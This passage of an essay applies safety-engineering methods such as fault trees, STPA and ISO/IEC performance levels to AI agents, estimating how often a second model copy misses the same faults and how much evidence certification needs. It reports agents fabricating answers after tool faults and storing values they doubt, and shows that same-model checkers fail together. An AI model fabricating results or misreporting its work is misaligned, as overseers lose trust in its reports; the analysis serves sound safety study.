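The plant decided to check the probes every 15 days and test both alarms before each production cycle. It also planned to install probes that use different technologies. An ultrasonic sensor mounted above the water, for instance, wouldn't foul in the same way. The 15-day check can become a shared cause of failure if a technician refits both probes wrongly on the same day, so servicing them in alternate weeks would be safer.

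### A fault tree for an agent

Suppose an agent copies prices from a supplier's list into a shop's database every night. A second copy of the same model looks at each result and approves or rejects the change. The tree for a wrong price has three branches under an AND gate:

- The shop's database receives a wrong price (AND gate)
  - The supplier's tool returns a wrong price and no error: 0.01
  - The agent stores the price (OR gate)
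    - It misses the fault: 0.412
    - It notices the fault and stores the price anyway: unknown
  - The second copy approves the change: unknown

The 0.01 is made up. The 0.412 is the share of quiet faults that agents missed in Kraishan's trials. Agents sometimes use a value they have reason to doubt, as in the experiments by Dip and colleagues, but the calculation below leaves that event out.

If the second copy misses faults as often as the agent but independently of it, 17% of faults (0.412 × 0.412) get past both. If it misses exactly the same faults, 41.2% get past both, and the check catches nothing the agent missed. In a list of 10,000 prices with 100 quiet faults, about 17 wrong prices would reach the database in the first case and about 41 in the second.

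Two copies can miss the same faults even if neither influences the other. Suppose 30% of quiet faults contain no clue, so every reader misses them. Suppose each copy also misses 16% of the rest by chance. Each copy then misses 41.2% overall (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.16). Both miss the same fault 32% of the time (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.16²), nearly twice the 17% expected if their misses were independent. A checker could catch the faults that contain no clue only if it had other evidence, such as last week's price or the supplier's invoice.

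### Programs written separately

Software engineers faced this question long before language models existed. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program, and the system uses the answer that most versions give. The method works best if the versions fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do.

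Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Every program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran the programs on a million more and compared the results with a trusted version's. Six programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same input about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed.

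About half of the faults occurred in more than one program, and an early analysis found that every shared fault appeared in programs from both universities. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is mathematically valid but gives wrong answers in borderline cases when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. One likely explanation is that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people who work alone still make mistakes on the same parts.

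The programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not extend to other software. They concluded that voting may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it is useless. Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it.

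Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify the assumption that failures are independent at the level of reliability the most critical software needs. If the target were one failure in a billion hours, testing a single computer for that long would take about 114,000 years.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the 200 tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, against 115 expected if failures were independent. Many programs had the same geometrical mistake, computing the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains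 them.

Voting still cut the average number of failures from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three, and Ron and colleagues recommend the technique. But one bad program accounted for more than half of all the failures, and voting easily removes such an outlier. About 68% of the groups never failed. The rest averaged about 416 failures each, close to the maximum of 419, so voting did almost nothing against the mistake that many programs shared.

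A broader test covered 224 programming problems and twelve mostly small or older models. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct solutions from 88% to 91%. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, calculated that this was 44% of the gain independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from the same model, the figure was 24%. Using different prompts made almost no difference. Failures also coincided more on unusual inputs, such as the largest permitted value, where a backup is most useful.

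### Errors that language models share

An agent's checker judges a result rather than writing a program, so studies of models as judges are closer to the case in the tree. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models labelled about 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 of them, although independence predicts fewer than one such item. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, on a scale where 0 means no connection and 1 means identical errors. A formula from survey statistics converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

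9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39) = about 2.2

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result, with ten judges worth about 3.5 independent ones. Errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39 between two versions of one model that differed only in their random training seed, and at 0.24 on average between different models. Using another company's model therefore seems to help, but it removes only part of the problem.

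More accurate models may not make more independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong. Two models from different companies, Google and Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

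AI models also make correlated errors in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Unexpected events make some correlation unavoidable, but they affect human forecasters as well.

By contrast, *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview made largely different errors when checking whether agents' work met a list of requirements. Their sets of errors overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks, which the paper attributes to differences in strictness between the models. These models are stronger than those in most of the other studies, so the result deserves weight. But a small overlap doesn't prove that the errors are independent. If two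 checkers each err on 10% of items independently, both err on 1% and at least one errs on 19%, so they share only about 5% of their combined errors.

Unlike these studies, *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) had models check their own work. It tested six small open models that answer questions about medical images. In a fresh session, each model judged whether an answer was correct, and on average the models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers. The odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher if the answer was its own, even though nobody told it who had written the answer. Hiding the first answer and asking the model to solve the problem again didn't help much, because it made the same error or a compatible one in 79.0% of cases.

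*QED* (2026) describes a system that writes mathematical proofs. When one model wrote and checked proofs in separate calls, it often missed subtle flaws in its own work, which suggests that the problem is not limited to small models.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how many quiet faults the price agent and its checker both miss. If each misses a share p of the faults and their errors have a correlation r, both miss a share of p² + r × p × (1 − p).

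| Assumption about the checker | Quiet faults that both miss |
|---|---|
| Independent errors | 17% |
| Correlation of 0.24, the average between different models in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 23% |
| Correlation of 0.39, as in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | 26% |
| Accepts 71% of the agent's mistakes, as in the study by Jin and colleagues | 29% |
| Identical errors | 41% |

The best guess is therefore that a second copy would catch perhaps 25% to 30% of what the agent misses. That makes it worth having, although most of what the agent misses would still get through. The figures behind this estimate come from studies of text judgments and medical images, not of faulty tool results.

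A more specific check works better than a second opinion. Jin and colleagues had the model find a visual detail that would distinguish the proposed answer from a rival, then look for that detail without seeing either answer. This reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 14.6 percentage points compared with the best method that relied on an independent second judgment. For the price agent, an equivalent check would be whether the new price is more than 20% above last week's, which ordinary code could test.

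### What a fault tree leaves out

A fault tree contains only the branches that somebody thought of. At Buncefield, an engineer could have drawn a branch for the high-level switch and given it a failure rate based on wear. But the periodic test disabled the switch for reasons unrelated to wear. After such a test, its probability of failure was close to one, regardless of the rate on the data sheet. Only someone who knew what the padlock was for could have added a branch for the test.

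Leaving a branch out of a fault tree lowers the calculated risk, so a careless analysis can make a system look safer than a careful one would. Siddique (2026) argues in *The Competence Shadow* that nobody can verify before deployment that a hazard analysis is complete, and that five experienced engineers would draw five different trees for the same system.

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) makes a further objection to using fault trees for AI, and to using failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers consider how each part of a system could fail. Engineers developed both methods for hardware that fails at random and at measurable rates. Software failures are systematic, so engineers can learn little from a failure rate about the design mistake behind them. Specification faults, the largest group in HSE's incidents, never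 appear as a broken part.

Khlaaf concludes that these methods do not suit AI systems. That seems right for the probabilities but too strong for the fault tree itself. The price agent's minimal cut sets show that once the agent has missed a fault, only the checker can catch it, whatever the probabilities are. A miss rate can also be measured, but it applies only to the test conditions, whereas a valve's failure rate carries over reasonably well to another valve in similar service.

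Even under test conditions, the miss rate is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Kraishan's 41.2% runs from about 29% to 54%, so two independent copies could both miss from 8% to 29% of quiet faults. Changing the model can shift the miss rate as much. Across all types of fault, the ordinary Qwen3 model missed 16% and the reasoning version missed 32.5%. Small changes in the surrounding software also matter, as in the experiments by He and colleagues. A developer who updates the model or rewrites its instructions should therefore measure the probabilities of the basic events again.

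### Unsafe commands instead of broken parts

Nancy Leveson, one of the two researchers behind the 1986 experiment, later developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) at MIT. STPA treats accidents as failures of control, so the analysis doesn't start from broken parts. The analyst lists the losses to prevent, draws a diagram of what controls what, and asks how each command could be unsafe. The analyst then looks for reasons why a controller might issue each unsafe command, including an incorrect model of the situation.

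In the shop, the agent is the controller, the price table is the process under control, and "write this price" is the command. The agent gets its feedback from the supplier's list and from reading the table. A manager controls the agent through its instructions and reads a nightly report. The loss to prevent is that customers pay a wrong price. STPA asks about four kinds of unsafe command:

| Unsafe command | What the price agent does | Possible reason |
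|---|---|---|
| Given when it causes harm | Writes a dollar price as if it were in euros | The supplier has changed the currency of its list |
| Not given when needed | Leaves an old price in place | It takes a missing product to mean "no change" |
| Given too early, too late or in the wrong order | Raises a price during a sale | Nobody told it when the sale ends |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | Updates half the products | It reaches its limit on tool calls |

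Any of this can happen without a broken part. The last reason is quite realistic, since 27% of Kraishan's trials ended because the agent reached the limit of 15 tool calls.

The dollar price doesn't fit the fault tree, in which the tool returns a wrong value. Here the tool returns the right value, and a second copy of the model would receive the same number. An analyst who has found this unsafe command can require software outside the agent to reject any list that doesn't state the expected currency.

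STPA might also have helped at the plastics plant, because it would have led analysts to ask how the control system could allow a batch to start with the basin nearly empty. The system allowed it because it treated the lack of a signal from one dirty probe as permission to start.

Researchers have begun to apply STPA to AI. In 2023, Rismani and colleagues used it on image generators and found hazards in the interactions between models, users and development teams. In 2025, Simon Mylius applied it to a published safety argument for an AI agent inside an AI company and identified causes that a less structured analysis might miss. Both analyses were done on paper, so they show that STPA can identify plausible hazards, but they can't establish how many accidents it would prevent.

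The main criticism of STPA is that it gives no probabilities, so a depot can't use it to decide whether a tank needs one trip or two. It is also laborious, since a system with 20 commands has 80 entries to consider before anyone looks for causes. And an analyst can leave a controller off the diagram as easily as a branch off a fault tree. When Sulaman and colleagues compared STPA with failure modes and effects analysis on a car's collision-avoidance system in 2019, STPA found more software hazards and the older method found more component failures. Most types of hazard turned up in both analyses, which weakens the case for replacing one method with the other.

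### Hazard analyses drafted by language models

These analyses take so much work that engineers have started using language models to draft them. Siddique reports that some vendors promise to cut safety certification effort by 60% to 80%, and summarises several tests with more modest results. In one, 64% of a model's responses contained useful information. In another, experts had to correct about half of the unsafe commands that ChatGPT-4 proposed for an STPA. Four models drafted another kind of hazard study that is common in the process industry, and produced valid scenarios only 19% to 37% of the time.

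Today's models are much stronger than ChatGPT-4 and would probably do better. But these tests mostly measure whether the entries in a draft are good. An engineer can correct a bad entry, but if the draft leaves out a hazard, there is no entry to prompt a correction.

A draft may also affect what the engineer looks for. Siddique argues that people who start from an AI's draft adopt its categories, spend most of their time checking its entries, and doubt their own ideas when the draft doesn't contain them. Managers who see a draft appear in minutes may shorten the schedule. Research on people who work with automation supports the general pattern, but the paper's mathematical model uses assumed values, such as the estimate that people spend 60% to 70% of their effort on checking.

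Suppose a system has 100 hazards, an engineer working alone finds 70, and a model finds 50. If they work separately and their findings are independent, the model also finds half of the 30 hazards the engineer misses, for a total of 85. If the engineer starts from the model's draft instead, 50 hazards remain, and the engineer has to find at least 20 of them, or 40%, to match working alone. An engineer who spends most of the day checking the draft could well find fewer.

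The order of work therefore matters. In the arrangement Siddique describes, the engineer completes an analysis first and then asks the model to find gaps in it. The model can then add hazards without narrowing the engineer's search, although the engineer may still give its suggestions too much weight. People could also list hazards separately from the model and combine the two lists at the end.

The figure of 85 assumes independence, which is doubtful here too. Language models learn from accident reports, textbooks and standards that engineers wrote, so they may overlook what the profession overlooks. The problem could be worse if the model that drafts the analysis also runs the agent. A model that tends to miss incomplete tool results may also fail to list them as a hazard.

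It is hard to test how many hazards a drafting model misses, because nobody has a complete list to compare against. Researchers could give a model a plant's drawings from before an accident and see whether it predicts what happened. But for well-known accidents such as Buncefield, the investigation report is probably in the model's training data, so a fair test would need accidents with no published account.

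## Performance levels and the evidence needed to claim one

A hazard analysis identifies what could go wrong, but engineers must then decide how reliable each protection must be. A guard on a conveyor that might bruise a finger can be allowed to fail more often than the gate interlock on a robot that could kill someone. ISO 13849-1 sets a required performance level for each safety function and gives a method for checking whether a design reaches it.

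### Three questions about the hazard

A guide to the standard by IFA (2017), the research institute of Germany's accident insurers, explains how the designer answers three questions. Would the injury normally heal, or would it be permanent or fatal? Are people exposed to the hazard often? Could they get out of the way? Exposure counts as frequent if someone enters the danger zone more than once every 15 minutes, or if people spend more than a twentieth of the operating time there. The answers lead to a required level:

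| Injury | Exposure | Avoidance possible | Avoidance scarcely possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | Seldom | a | b |
| Slight | Frequent | b | c |
| Serious | Seldom | c | d |
| Serious | Frequent | d | e |

Whether a person can avoid the hazard may depend only on physical facts, such as how fast a part moves and whether there is room to step back. For example, rollers that turn away from an operator's hand can't normally draw it in. But a control fault could reverse them, so the designer has to assume that this might happen.

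If a dangerous event is unlikely, for example because similar machines have had few accidents, the designer may lower the required performance level by one. IFA adds that the requirement must not fall below the level of those machines, because their protection may explain their good record.

### The scales

Each performance level (PL) corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour. According to IDEC, a maker of industrial controls, the range for PL a is from one failure per 100,000 hours up to, but not including, one per 10,000 hours.

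| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | About one failure in |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 hours |
| b | 0.000003 to 0.00001 | 100,000 to 330,000 hours |
| c | 0.000001 to 0.000003 | 330,000 to 1 million hours |
| d | 0.0000001 to 0.000001 | 1 to 10 million hours |
| e | Below 0.0000001 | More than 10 million hours |

An hourly rate suits a robot gate, which workers open many times a day. The high-level trip on a petrol tank may have nothing to do for years, so it makes more sense to ask how often it fails when the plant needs it. ISO (2023) excludes such "low demand" functions from ISO 13849-1 and refers to IEC 61508, which grades them by failures per demand:

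| Safety integrity level | Failures per demand | About one failure in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 demands |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 demands |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 demands |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 demands |

IEC 61508 also has an hourly scale for functions needed more than once a year. On that scale, PL d corresponds to SIL 2.

### A robot gate at PL d

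Suppose workers enter a robot cell through its gate three times an hour, day and night, and stay for 45 seconds each time. The arm could crush them and moves too fast to dodge. Their exposure is classed as "seldom", so the table gives PL d. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218, the robot standard, required the same level by default.

The designer can reach PL d through a combination of architecture, component life, diagnostic coverage and protection against failures with a shared cause. The architecture here has two channels. In each, a switch contact senses whether the gate is open, one half of a safety relay processes the signal, and a contactor (a heavy-duty electrical switch) cuts the power to the motors. If one channel fails, the other still stops the robot, an arrangement the standard calls category 3.

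Component life comes from manufacturers' data. For parts that wear with use, they state the number of operations after which 10% have failed dangerously. Suppose this is 400,000 for the contactor. The gate opens 26,280 times a year, so:

mean time to dangerous failure = 400,000 ÷ (0.1 × 26,280) = about 152 years

A contactor reaches 400,000 operations after about 15 years, and the standard expects the site to replace it by then, so the 152-year figure is not its service life.

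Suppose the relay half has a mean time of 100 years and the switch contact 60. Rounding the contactor to 150 years, the failure rates in one channel add up:

1/150 + 1/100 + 1/60 = 1/30 per year, or 3.8 per million hours

One channel alone would therefore earn only PL b.

Each time the gate opens, the relay also compares the two switch contacts and checks that both contactors have released. If it finds a fault, it keeps the robot stopped until someone repairs the fault. If these checks detect 90% of dangerous failures, the rest go undetected at a rate of 0.38 per million hours in each channel.

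To protect against shared causes, the designer earns points for measures such as separating the cables or using different technologies. The design needs at least 65 points out of 100. The standard's calculation then assumes that 2% of failures affect both channels. The protection can be lost in two ways:

one cause disables both channels: 0.02 × 3.8 = 0.08 per million hours

one channel has failed unnoticed when the other fails: 2 × 0.033 × 3.8 = 0.25 per million hours

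total: 0.33 per million hours

The 0.033 is the average probability, over a 20-year service life, that a given channel has already failed unnoticed. The total is within the range for PL d. Without the self-checks, the same two channels would have about 1.4 failures per million hours, which is within the range for PL c.

The result also depends on how the designer defines the safety function, so the performance level can change without any change to the machine. IFA gives the example of a gate that stops five drives, only two of which endanger the person who opens it. If each drive added 0.15 failures per million hours to the 0.33, counting all five would give 1.08, which is too high for PL d, while counting two would give 0.63, which meets it. IFA recommends counting only the dangerous drives, which is reasonable.

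These calculations would not reveal a gate that is too close to the arm, or a test that leaves a switch disabled, as happened at Buncefield. The standard addresses these systematic failures through requirements on design, software and validation, which apply however low the failure rate is.

### Three million clean hours

Suppose a learned agent decides when the robot may move, and its developers want to show that it fails dangerously less than once per million hours, the highest rate PL d allows. They have no component failure rates to add up, so they run the agent and count failures.

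If each hour carries a failure probability p, the chance of n hours without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p is about 3 ÷ n

Demonstrating a rate of no more than one dangerous failure per million hours therefore takes three million hours of operation without such a failure. A single agent running continuously would need 342 years. If one dangerous failure occurs during that time, the total required rises to about 4.7 million hours.

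Ten thousand copies working at once would collect three million operating hours in 12.5 days, faster than most valve manufacturers could. The 30 million hours for PL e would take only about four months.

But the hours count only if they resemble the agent's real work. Three million hours in a simulator whose sensors never freeze would provide no evidence of how the agent handles a frozen sensor. If a sensor freezes once in 10,000 hours of service, three million representative hours would include about 300 frozen sensors. If the agent handled all of them correctly, the same rule would show that it mishandles at most 1% of frozen sensors.

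Running many copies for a short period also misses conditions that occur only at certain times. Twelve and a half days from 1 June include no month-end, clock change or frost. And because every copy runs the same model, a situation that makes one fail will probably make many fail. As a rough estimate, using the earlier formula for judges with correlated errors, if the copies' failures had a correlation of only 0.01, ten thousand copies would provide only as much evidence as about 99 independent ones, and the test would take three and a half years.

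Somebody also has to notice the failures. If reviewers find only half of them, the bound doubles to 6 ÷ n, and the agent needs six million hours with no failure found. Reviewers can miss an agent's failures because a wrong figure in a report can look correct.

Letting the ten thousand copies control real robots during the test would also expose people to an agent that nobody has shown to be safe. The developers could instead let the agent propose movements while a conventional controller runs the robot, but then the agent never has to deal with the consequences of its own decisions, so the conditions are less representative.

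### After an update

A record of failure-free hours applies only to the combination of model, instructions and tools that produced it. A factory that replaces a worn contactor with another of the same type can keep using the old failure data, because the new part has the same design and does the same job. A replacement model has the same job but may behave differently in any situation.

Smaller changes can matter as much. In the airline experiment by He and colleagues, removing one cue from the surrounding software stopped agents from discovering false success messages in time. A new tool can change an agent's behaviour even if the model stays the same, for instance by returning an empty list where the old one returned an error.

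Evidence gathered before a change can still be useful after it. IEC 61508 accepts operating history as "proven in use" if the earlier product and conditions were close enough to the new ones. Engineers can often show that a change to one module of a conventional program can't affect another, but nobody can trace which of a learned model's behaviours depend on a particular sentence in its instructions, so its developers have to test again.

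A company with ten thousand copies could repeat a 12.5-day test after every update, but a factory with ten copies would need 34 years each time. The factory would therefore have to rely on hours that others collected under their own conditions. It may also not know when the test needs repeating. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that an outside company often maintains the model and may change it without notice. A factory can reduce this problem by requiring a fixed version in its contract, but it then goes without improvements.

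### A 17.3% failure rate and SIL 1

SIL 1 lets a safety function fail on up to 10% of demands. In experiments by Kaynar and colleagues, agents fabricated an answer in 17.3% of runs with a tool fault, and in 10.8% even with the full monitor. If each fault counts as a demand on the agent to recover or report the problem, both rates are too high for SIL 1.

One of the four agents, DeepSeek-V4, did meet the SIL 1 limit, fabricating in 5.5% of its 525 runs. But it fabricated in 27.2% of the runs with partial data, so the average depends on which faults occur. At the pooled rates for all four agents, fabrication would occur in 9.3% of cases, just inside SIL 1, at a site where 90% of faults are locked databases and 10% are partial data. If the two faults were equally common, the rate would be 22.2%. The researchers chose the faults to compare them, not to reproduce the mix at any particular site.

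Failures per demand are used when demands are rare, at most one a year. An agent that meets one tool fault a day is measured by failures per hour instead. If it fabricates in 17.3% of those cases, it does so about every six days, or 0.0072 times an hour, which is 72 times the upper limit for PL a. A fabrication rate of exactly 10% would still give 42 times the limit.

The comparison is partly unfair to the agents, because the standards count only dangerous failures and most wrong revenue totals don't injure anyone. But some failures could be dangerous even when the agent reports them honestly. For example, if an agent correctly reports that it can't read the tank level but leaves the inlet open, the tank could overflow.

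The measurement also has errors. A language model graded the answers, and a second model agreed with its grades in 94% of the runs in a sample. Disagreement in 6% of runs matters a lot when deciding whether a rate is above or below 10%, though little when comparing 17% with 38%.

Even if better tests showed that an agent had a 5% failure rate under realistic faults, it wouldn't qualify for SIL 1. The standard also requires a specified safety function, an architecture that suits the level, a controlled development process and an assessment by people independent of the developers. The 10% limit covers random hardware failures, but the agent's fabrications are systematic failures because they come from its training and design. An agent that runs the process is also part of the normal control system, and HSE limits the reliability that a plant can claim for that system.

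### Software graded by how people build it

Software failures are systematic, so engineers can't grade a program from data on wear. The standards instead set requirements for writing and checking safety software, and these become stricter as the level rises.

The 2015 edition of ISO 13849-1 requires all safety software to have a documented specification, a modular structure and functional tests. At PL c and d, developers must also control every version, use suitable programming languages and test more extensively. For embedded software at PL e, the standard refers to the IEC 61508 requirements for SIL 3. Khlaaf calls this approach "production excellence".

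Reviews and tests probably reduce the number of mistakes, but nobody can calculate the failure rate that a particular set of reviews and tests will achieve. A claim that they achieve one failure per million hours rests on engineering judgment and experience with similar software.

For learned models, even that link is weak. A programmer can write a rule that the robot must stop when the gate opens, and a reviewer can find the lines that implement it. But if the robot must stop when a camera shows a person, nobody can write down every arrangement of pixels that counts as a person. Developers collect example images, and training adjusts millions of numbers until most of the answers are right. Khlaaf notes that a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns, and a reviewer can't find the requirement in the trained numbers either.

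Test coverage is also much less informative for an image model. Developers of conventional safety software measure how many lines and branches their tests have exercised, since an untested branch may hide a mistake. An image model performs largely the same multiplications and additions for every picture, so one test can exercise nearly all its code and still give little idea of what the model will do with the next picture.

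### Standards for AI in safety functions

ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), is the main official document on this problem. As a technical report, it informs developers but sets no requirements. When it was published, mature functional safety standards did not cover AI, and some prohibited it. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, for example, recommends against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above.

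The report separates three uses of AI. A learned model can be part of the safety function, as when a camera system stops a robot. A conventional safety function, such as a gate interlock, can protect people from equipment that a learned model controls. Engineers can also use AI to help design a safety function, for example by having a language model draft a hazard analysis. The evidence needed for the model differs greatly between these cases. With the gate interlock, the designer can calculate the performance level without knowing the model's failure rate, provided the interlock covers the hazard.

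The report also classifies AI technology by whether developers can meet existing standards directly, can meet them with additional measures, or have no known way to meet them. The standards are easiest to meet when a model represents a well-understood physical relationship. For example, engineers can check a model that estimates a motor's temperature from its current against the physics of heating. They have no comparable theory for recognising a person in a photograph, so they can't show that a model for that task is complete.

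More training data won't necessarily fix this. If a developer has 100,000 pictures of people standing in a robot cell and 40 of people lying on the floor, adding another 100,000 pictures of people standing may improve the average score but make the model worse at recognising someone on the floor, who most needs help. ISO/IEC warns that repeated observation of common cases can draw a model away from rare but real ones, and that a model that keeps learning in service gradually departs from the behaviour its developers tested.

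A successor, TS 22440, is in preparation. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* for part 2, the guidance, describes a joint working group of ISO and IEC's AI committee and IEC's functional safety committee. Part 2 keeps the three uses of AI and adds material on how security threats can affect safety. Part 3 contains worked examples. The catalogue entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* shows that the comment period on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026, and lists no later stage. Even when finished, TS 22440 will be a technical specification, which ranks below a full international standard.

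### European machinery law

In Europe, a manufacturer who follows a recognised standard such as ISO 13849-1 can presume that the machine meets the corresponding legal requirements. Those requirements will change on 20 January 2027, when the EU's Machinery Regulation replaces a directive from 2006, according to CECheck's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*.

As adopted in 2023, the regulation requires an outside body to assess safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. This wording clearly covers a system that keeps learning in the factory, but it may not cover a model frozen after training, which is probably what most manufacturers would deliver.

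The EU's AI Act would have added requirements for high-risk systems, such as rules on training data, record-keeping and human oversight. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this for machinery. It has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that the omnibus moves machinery from one section of an annex to another, so the AI Act's technical obligations for high-risk systems no longer apply to it directly. Manufacturers should therefore not need a second conformity assessment under the AI Act. Instead, the European Commission has to add health and safety requirements for AI to the machinery rules. KAN, the German commission that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation, notes in *Digital Omnibus on AI* that lawmakers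 introduced this amendment at short notice and that it was contentious for a long time.

In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, the trade unionists Ståhl and Romani (2026) criticise the result. The Commission has until August 2028 to act, so the Machinery Regulation could apply for about a year and a half without the new AI requirements. Manufacturers can use the AI Act's standards in the meantime, but a standard can't give workers a protection that the law doesn't guarantee. Ståhl and Romani also fear that a narrower definition of "safety component" could exclude systems such as AI-supported braking.

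In their example, a forklift's AI fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind a stack of boxes. The emergency brake never engages, and no record shows the driver whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. The example is realistic, but the general legal requirements for safe control systems would still apply to the forklift. The 2023 text also requires software-based safety systems to record data on their safety decisions and keep it for a year, though for the authorities rather than the driver. The law mainly lacks requirements specific to learning, such as a check on whether the training images included people partly hidden by boxes.

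### Advice to infrastructure operators

Nine security agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), gave more direct advice in December 2025. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is for operators of facilities such as power stations and waterworks. It warns that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" there, because they may be unreliable and can invent plausible information.

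The guidance accepts some uses of AI. It describes small predictive models that run close to the equipment, for example to detect unusual vibration, and language models that typically run on business networks with data exported from the plant. CISA prefers that the plant send data out and that the AI system have no permanent connection back in, so an error in the analysis can't open a valve by itself.

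CISA also states that adding AI to a plant inevitably creates new failure states. It says operators should include these in their safety procedures, plan how to bypass or replace the AI system, and set thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation. A threshold might be ten wrong predictions in a week. This works only if somebody can recognise a wrong prediction, so it suits maintenance forecasts better than judgments about rare emergencies, because engineers can compare a forecast with the worn part.

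Operators should also know what share of the system's alarms are false. Suppose one machine in 1,000 is about to fail, and the model flags 90% of the failing machines but also 1% of the healthy ones. In 10,000 checks, it gives nine correct warnings and about 100 false ones. A model with seemingly good scores could therefore add to the alarm problem in control rooms.

Two parts of the advice are harder to follow. The agencies recommend keeping a person involved when AI influences control, but most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment let a dangerous command through, and CISA itself cautions that problems can escalate before operators notice them. The agencies also advise operators to keep refining models with new plant data, but ISO/IEC warns that continual improvement undermines earlier validation. Operators can reconcile the two by testing every new version in a simulation before using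 it, as CISA recommends, but they should then weigh the benefit of each refinement against the effort of testing it.

The guidance is voluntary and a year old, and language models have improved considerably since. This weakens the argument that they are unreliable, but certification is still a problem because CISA also notes that AI systems may not meet the safety standards required in these plants.

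### Defining where an agent may work

Khlaaf responds to the missing evidence by narrowing the claim. Developers of driverless cars define an operational design domain, the conditions in which a car is supposed to drive safely, such as motorways in clear weather. Khlaaf proposes the same for other AI systems and compares it with aviation, where authorities certify a particular aircraft design rather than vehicles in general.

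The assessor describes the system's application, the people involved, how data and commands enter and leave the system, the groups it might treat unfairly, and the assets at risk. For each combination of these, the assessor looks for hazards, rates their severity and probability, and adds protection until the remaining risk is acceptable. In one of Khlaaf's examples, a calculation in a driverless car produces an invalid value instead of a speed limit, and the car accelerates out of control. A general score for the car's driving model would probably not reveal this hazard.

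For the agent that copies supplier prices, the domain might be euro price lists from three named suppliers, with no more than 10,000 products each. Ordinary code can check these conditions and reject any other list. The developers then only need to test on representative lists of this kind, which makes the clean hours much easier to collect.

If each of the method's five categories had ten entries, there would be 100,000 combinations to consider. Fixing the application would still leave 10,000, which is a lot of work. Khlaaf also leaves open how to estimate the probability of a hazard, although the risk rating and the performance level both require it.

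The work of Lee and colleagues suggests another objection. A boundary drawn at the start may not describe what the agent can do later, because developers discover many of a general model's abilities only after training and its behaviour varies with its instructions and context. It is also hard to draw a useful boundary around an assistant that people buy because it can handle almost any request. Khlaaf would require a separate assessment for each intended use of such an assistant, which most developers would find impractical.

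In *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) outline a path towards graded certification for agents, similar to the schemes in aviation and car safety. They survey power systems, vehicles and robots, high-performance computing and communication networks, and find the same gaps in each, including a lack of standard evaluations. Having the same gaps in each field supports a common framework. But a grade for agents would need an agreed test, and agents that pass it in a power-system simulator may still fail in a communication network.

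### Safety cases and their critics

Another way to present the evidence is a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. It consists of claims, evidence for them, and arguments connecting the two. For the robot gate, the claim might be that a person who opens the gate can't reach a moving arm. The evidence would include the PL d calculation, the measured stopping time and the distance from the gate to the arm.

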